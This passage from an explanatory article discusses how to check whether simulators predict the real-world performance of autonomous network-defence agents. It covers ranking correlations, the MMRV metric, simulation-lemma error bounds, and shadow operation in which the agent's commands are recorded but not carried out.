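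The improved figure is probably too high, though. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, kept the best, and measured the result with the same nine programs and in the same room they had used to choose it. Researchers could tune a cyber simulator similarly, for instance by adjusting its false-alert rate until it ranked defenders in the same order as the emulator. They would then need to check the match with defenders they had not used in the tuning.

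Correlations also have weaknesses. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that Pearson's correlation can be low even when the simulator ranks every program correctly, simply because the relationship is curved. Spearman's treats a swap between two nearly equal programs like a swap between a good one and a bad one. They propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

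MMRV = (1 / N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of programs, and vᵢⱼ is the difference between the real results of programs i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, or zero if it doesn't. The formula takes the largest vᵢⱼ for each program and averages these values over all programs, and a lower average is better.

For the cyber-range results, MMRV measures how many points a wrong ranking would lose. Using attack cost to predict total cost against the exploratory attacker gives an MMRV of 4,575 points, nearly as much as the penalty for switching off four healthy clients for the whole two hours. Using total cost against the guided attacker as the predictor gives an MMRV of only 1,139 points.

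Recent robotics results vary widely:

- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real results for picking up objects.
- *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five robot policies and found average correlations of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for three simulators.
- *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found correlations between 0.18 and 0.58, with the largest drops in performance on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact.

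Some of this variation may be due to chance, since a random ranking of five policies has a correlation of 0.7 or higher with the real one about 12% of the time. But the results also depend on the task and the simulator, so a good correlation in one setting doesn't guarantee one in another.

*A Practical Recipe* also requires that policies fail in the simulator for the same reasons as in reality. If moving the objects around lowers a real robot's performance more than changing the lighting does, the same should be true in the simulator. The cyber-range results allow a similar check. The next table starts from the guided attacker without users and shows how much each change adds to a defender's total cost.

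| Defender | Adding users | Switching to the exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained agent | 2,598 | 4,565 |
| Hand-written rule | 4,804 | 6,865 |
| Noise-free agent | 6,898 | 6,115 |
| Idle defender | −21 | 8,116 |

In a good simulator of this network, users should affect the noise-free agent about as much as the change of attacker does, and should barely affect the idle defender. A simulator in which users harmed no defender would lead designers to work on the wrong problem, even if it ranked the defenders correctly.

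### What has to change for networks

Unlike the obstacles in a robot navigation test, an attacker can look for a defender's weaknesses. A correlation between simulated and real results therefore holds only for the attackers in the test. An intruder who finds a tactic that the simulator models incorrectly has good reason to keep using it, so a mismatch that is rare in testing may become common in practice.

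The comparison should therefore include an attacker that has time to adapt to each defender, in both the simulator and the emulator. Researchers should report each defender's worst result as well as its average, because an adaptive attacker will try to cause the worst case. They should also repeat the comparison when attackers' tools change or someone retrains the defender.

Robotics studies can often use a single success rate, but a network defender can stop every attack and still do more harm than good by disrupting the services it protects. A simulation that predicts real security well may predict availability poorly, so each needs its own correlation between simulated and real scores.

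### A test plan

The following plan combines these requirements with the results of the audit:

1. Choose the defenders, and include one that does nothing and one that follows a simple rule.
2. Set aside some attackers and networks that nobody uses for training or tuning.
3. In the simulator, change one assumption at a time and record what happens to each defender's score, to the ranking and to the harm done.
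4. Run the same defenders, with the same weights, in the simulator and on an emulated network.
5. Report security and availability separately.

Comparing the trained defenders with the two simple ones shows what training adds, and comparing them with the idle one also shows whether a defence does more harm than the attack. McFadden and colleagues also recommend testing random actions, since much of a defender's score may come from the commands available to it rather than from what it has learned.

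Changing one assumption at a time makes it clear what caused a difference in scores. When McFadden and colleagues tested the order of moves in MiniCAGE, they also included defenders trained with a random order. When the defender moved first, the randomly trained group scored −19.9, behind the defenders trained to move first and just ahead of those trained to move second. When the attacker moved first, the randomly trained group scored −28.4, and the ranking reversed, with the defenders trained to move second now best and those trained to move first now worst. The bottom two groups were close in the first test, but the change at the top is too large to be chance. Researchers who tested only one order could therefore have recommended the wrong training method.

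The ranking of defenders can also stay the same while the harm they cause changes greatly. When Nyberg and colleagues added users to the guided attacker's episodes, the order of the four automated defenders did not change. But the noise-trained agent's total penalty, which had exceeded the idle defender's by 310 points without users, exceeded it by 2,929 with them. An organisation might accept the first difference in exchange for protection against other attackers, but would be much less likely to accept the second. The auditor should also count healthy machines disabled per day and the hours each service was unavailable, so that operators can interpret the result.

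The main weakness of one-at-a-time tests is that the effect of one assumption may depend on another. Adding users lowered the hand-written rule's score by 4,804 points with the guided attacker but only 571 with the exploratory one, whose scans were already triggering shutdowns. Testing every combination is rarely practical. With ten assumptions that can each be on or off, changing one at a time takes 11 configurations, adding every pair takes another 45, and testing every combination takes 1,024. An auditor can start with single changes, then test the pairs in which one assumption could plausibly hide or amplify the other.

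To compare a simulator with an emulator, Hicks and colleagues recommend checking that observations, possible actions, changes of state and rewards all match what happens with real software. Using the same scoring program in both doesn't ensure this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For example, the cyber range counts a command as effective once it is sent. This is accurate in a simulator where commands always work, but on a network that sometimes loses commands, the rule penalises shutdowns that never happened.

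### Why a small simulation error can matter

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if a nearly accurate simulator guaranteed a nearly accurate score. Reinforcement learning has a standard result about this, the simulation lemma. Let P be the transition probabilities of the real network and P̂ those of the simulator, and suppose that both use the same rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* states the lemma as

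Qπ − Q̂π = γ (I − γP̂π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) Vπ

Here Vπ is the expected total reward from each state on the real network under policy π. Qπ is the expected total after a particular first action, and Q̂π is its counterpart in the simulator. P̂π gives the simulator's transitions when the defender follows π, and I is the identity matrix. The term (P − P̂)Vπ is the error from mispredicting one step, and the inverse matrix adds up these errors over all future steps.

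To turn this into a limit on the error, let ε be the largest transition error for any state and action. To find it, take the difference between the real and simulated probability of each possible next state, ignore the signs and add them up. If each reward is between 0 and 1, then

|Qπ − Q̂π| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gives

0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99

The highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An error of 0.01 means moving only half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another. Even with an error this small, the guarantee ensures only that a defender who scores 100 in simulation will score at least 1 on the real network.

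The textbook's limit is looser than it needs to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, start from a version that is half as large, 49.5 in this example. They explain that the usual proof lets the same share of probability go wrong again at every step, until more has gone wrong than exists. By tracking how much the real and simulated networks still overlap, they prove a better limit. When the rewards are exactly right, it is

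1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

which is about 33 here. Nobody can improve on this without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In network terms, suppose that a simulated server stays healthy for ever and earns one point per step, for a total of 100. If the real server has a 0.5% chance of failing permanently at each step, its expected total is only about 67.

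A limit of 33 points out of 100 is still far too loose to certify a defender. The best policy for the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the real network by up to twice that limit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how researchers build simulators, since better analysis of the gap can't help.

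To guarantee a score within one point of the real one, ε would have to be about 0.0002, which means the simulator could misplace only about 0.01 percentage points of probability for any action in any state. Even CAGE 2 has around 10³⁹ states. Known errors are far larger. For example, the false-report rate was 1% in the noise-trained agent's training and 3.3% on the range with users. If the state includes what the defender observes, that difference alone makes ε at least 0.046 and raises the best possible limit on the gap between simulated and real scores to about 69 points.

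In practice, nobody can calculate ε for a working network. Saika and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure the fidelity of a cyber environment. An attacker who changes tactics also changes P, so even a correct measurement would go out of date.

The lemma describes the worst case and doesn't show that simulated scores are usually wrong. Many simulator errors occur in states that a defender never reaches or don't change its decisions. Kadian and colleagues' simulator came to predict the real robot's performance well, although its physics was still imperfect. But an accurate simulator doesn't guarantee good predictions, so researchers have to test the predictions directly.

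### Shadow operation

An emulated network shows whether commands work on real software, but it still differs from the real network. Its users follow schedules, its attacker is a program, and its designers may have made the same mistakes as the simulator's. Agreement between the simulator and the emulator could simply mean that they share an assumption, which is a reason to keep the emulator and add another test.

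The next step is shadow operation, in which the agent receives the real network's alerts and chooses commands as usual, but the software records each command without carrying it out. Human responders continue to defend the network, so the agent's bad decisions harm nobody. The users, false alerts and base rate of attacks are all real.

An organisation could first test an agent on stored alerts. The interface that Nyberg and colleagues released can run offline on saved Wazuh data, with limited functionality. Replaying several months of alerts would quickly show whether the agent would repeatedly shut down much of the office network during normal activity. Live operation would then test whether it copes with delays, missing data and changes to the network.

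Investigators should establish whether each machine the agent recommended shutting down was compromised. They can then compare the confirmed share with the threshold for a worthwhile shutdown, which was about 71% for a client on the cyber range. If they confirmed a compromise in only 30 of 100 cases, the agent would not be ready to act on its own. They also need to inspect some machines that the agent left alone, or they will miss intrusions that neither the agent nor the responders noticed.

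Responders should not see the recommendations at first, because they might follow them and make the agent look better than it is. The trial also needs to be long enough, because an agent that makes no harmful recommendations in 30 days could still have a true rate as high as one every ten days, at 95% confidence. Real intrusions may be too rare to measure detection, in which case the organisation would have to add authorised test attacks.

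Shadow operation can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted. Suppose the agent recommends isolating a server and the responders watch the server instead. Everything that follows depends on their decision, including the alerts the agent sees next. Shadow operation also can't show how an attacker would adapt to the agent's actions, because the agent never acts. If the agent repeats its recommendation every 30 seconds, the repeats should count as one decision.

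The organisation therefore still needs the emulator to test what the agent's commands do and how an adaptive attacker responds, while shadow operation tests the agent against real alerts and users. If the agent does well in both, the organisation could let it carry out a few easily reversed commands, such as temporarily blocking a connection, and continue to record the rest as recommendations.
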